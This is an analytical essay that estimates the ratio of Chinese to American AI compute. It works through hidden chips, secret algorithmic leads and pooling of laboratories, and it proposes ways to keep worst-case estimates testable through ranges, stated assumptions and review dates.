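A reasonable starting value for the ratio of Chinese to American compute is 0.1, since the Institute for Progress projected that the five largest American developers would have ten times the compute of the five largest Chinese ones. If outsiders have missed half of the rival's compute, the true ratio is 0.2. The table, in which 1 means parity, adds a secret lead in algorithms at several rates of yearly improvement.

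| Secret efficiency lead | If the chip count is right | If outsiders missed half of the rival's compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| One year, at 3 times a year | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| One year, at 6 times a year | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| One year, at 10 times a year | 1.0 | 2.0 |

At three to six times a year, neither error alone is enough for parity, and at three times a year even both together fall short. At ten times a year, Epoch AI's best guess, a one-year lead would be enough without any hidden chips. But other developers have typically reproduced new methods within about seven months, so a year is a long time to keep a method secret. A seven-month lead at ten times a year, with half the rival's compute missed, gives 0.77, which is short of parity.

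Two large errors are less likely than one, but how much less likely depends on whether the errors are related. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But a state that is good at hiding chips is probably also good at hiding research. If the second error has a 30% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 3%.

The lags of released models offer a rough check on the starting value. The compute used to train frontier models has risen fivefold a year, and if algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute rises 15-fold. A rival with a starting value of 0.1 should then be about ten months behind. Lags of four to eight months imply values between 0.4 and 0.16, so the best Chinese models are somewhat better than the chip ratio alone would predict.

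Missed chips, efficient algorithms and distillation could each explain the difference. An analyst who starts from the test-based estimate of 0.4 should not multiply it by two for missed chips and by three for secret algorithms, because the models' scores already reflect some of both. Any extra factor should cover only chips and methods that Chinese developers have not yet used in a released model.

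### Five laboratories in one project

The main weakness of this ceiling is that it treats the laboratories as separate. Suppose each country's compute is divided equally among its five largest developers, so that each American laboratory has ten times as much as each Chinese one. If Beijing put all five Chinese laboratories' chips into a single project, that project would have five times as much compute as one Chinese laboratory has now, or half as much as each American laboratory, without any smuggled or undiscovered chips.

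Every value in the table above would then be five times as high. If the estimate missed half the rival's compute, the pooled project would reach parity without any secret algorithm. Even if the chip count were right, a secret one-year lead in algorithms would take the project to 1.5, above parity, assuming algorithmic efficiency triples each year. One large error would therefore be enough for parity. The AI Futures Project expected China to pool its chips in much this way.

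Pooling the chips of five laboratories can yield at most five times as many as the largest one already has. If the largest held two-fifths of the total, pooling would yield only 2.5 times as many. But China has more than five laboratories to combine. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) compares three American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones.

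Pooling would be difficult. The laboratories use both Nvidia and Huawei chips, which need different software, and their data centres are far apart. They are also commercial rivals, and a single project would try fewer ideas than several competing ones. These problems would slow a pooled project, though probably not by a factor of five.

Outsiders would have a reasonable chance of noticing a complete merger. Prices would rise and releases would stop, because chips can't serve customers and train a secret model at the same time. Well-known researchers would also change employers. A partial merger would be much harder to notice. Laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, and they could lend that share to a joint project while still serving the public. Chip records, which give the best ceiling on a country's total compute, would show no change.

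The United States could respond by pooling its own laboratories to restore the ten-to-one ratio, but only after it had noticed. Analysts in Beijing have more to fear from pooling, because a single American project with all five developers' chips would have 50 times the compute of one Chinese laboratory.

### Keeping an estimate testable

Even a reasonable worst-case estimate can be written so that no evidence could count against it. An analyst can avoid this by giving a range instead of a single alarming figure, stating the assumptions, listing in advance what evidence would lower the estimate, and setting a date to review it.

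For example, an analyst in December 2026 might write that the strongest Chinese project has between 10% and 60% of the effective compute of the strongest American one. The upper figure assumes that outsiders have missed half of China's compute, that a secret method triples the project's effective compute, equal to a year of progress, and that the large laboratories have not pooled their chips. A reader who thinks pooling is likely would want a higher upper figure. The analyst then sets a review for 1 June 2027 and adds a list like the one below.

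| Observation before the review | What the analyst will do |
|---|---|
| Fresh evidence on smuggling and rentals confirms the current chip count | Lower the top of the range to 45% |
| The next two Chinese flagship models trail by eight months or more on private tests | Lower the top of the range to 50% |
| A Chinese developer quickly matches an American model that it could not have copied | Raise the bottom of the range to 30% |
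| Two large laboratories stop releasing models and move staff to a joint project | Recalculate the range with pooled chips |

The numbers are illustrative. Because the list is written in advance, the analyst can't later dismiss a reassuring result as irrelevant. CAISI took a similar precaution by fixing its benchmarks before testing V4.

An analyst who says that no search result could lower an estimate must also accept that none could raise it, because the possible estimates after a search, weighted by their chances, have to average to the current one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance of a secret program and a 70% chance that the next search will find nothing. If finding nothing would lower the estimate to 15%, then finding something must raise it to about 32%.

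The review date matters because these estimates go out of date quickly. If algorithms improve threefold a year, an efficiency figure is off by a factor of about 1.7 after six months. A fixed date also exposes forecasts that keep slipping, as when American agencies in the early Cold War kept pushing back the predicted date of an imagined Soviet attack.

One objection is that a rival who learns what analysts are looking for can hide it. Beijing would learn from a published list which laboratories should keep releasing models and which researchers should stay visible. The objection is serious for signs that are easy to fake, such as service speeds, job advertisements and publications. Analysts should give those signs little weight, or deposit a private list of them with a review board before the evidence comes in, so that the board can later check that nobody changed it. Test-makers similarly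 keep some questions secret.

A rival's knowledge of what outsiders look for matters less when the signs are hard to remove. The Soviet Union knew about American spy planes and satellites and still couldn't hide its launch complexes. A rival that knows outsiders count its chips can lower the count only by smuggling them, which is slow and risky, or by buying fewer, which leaves it weaker. Publishing what outsiders check also gives a rival with nothing to hide a way to show it.
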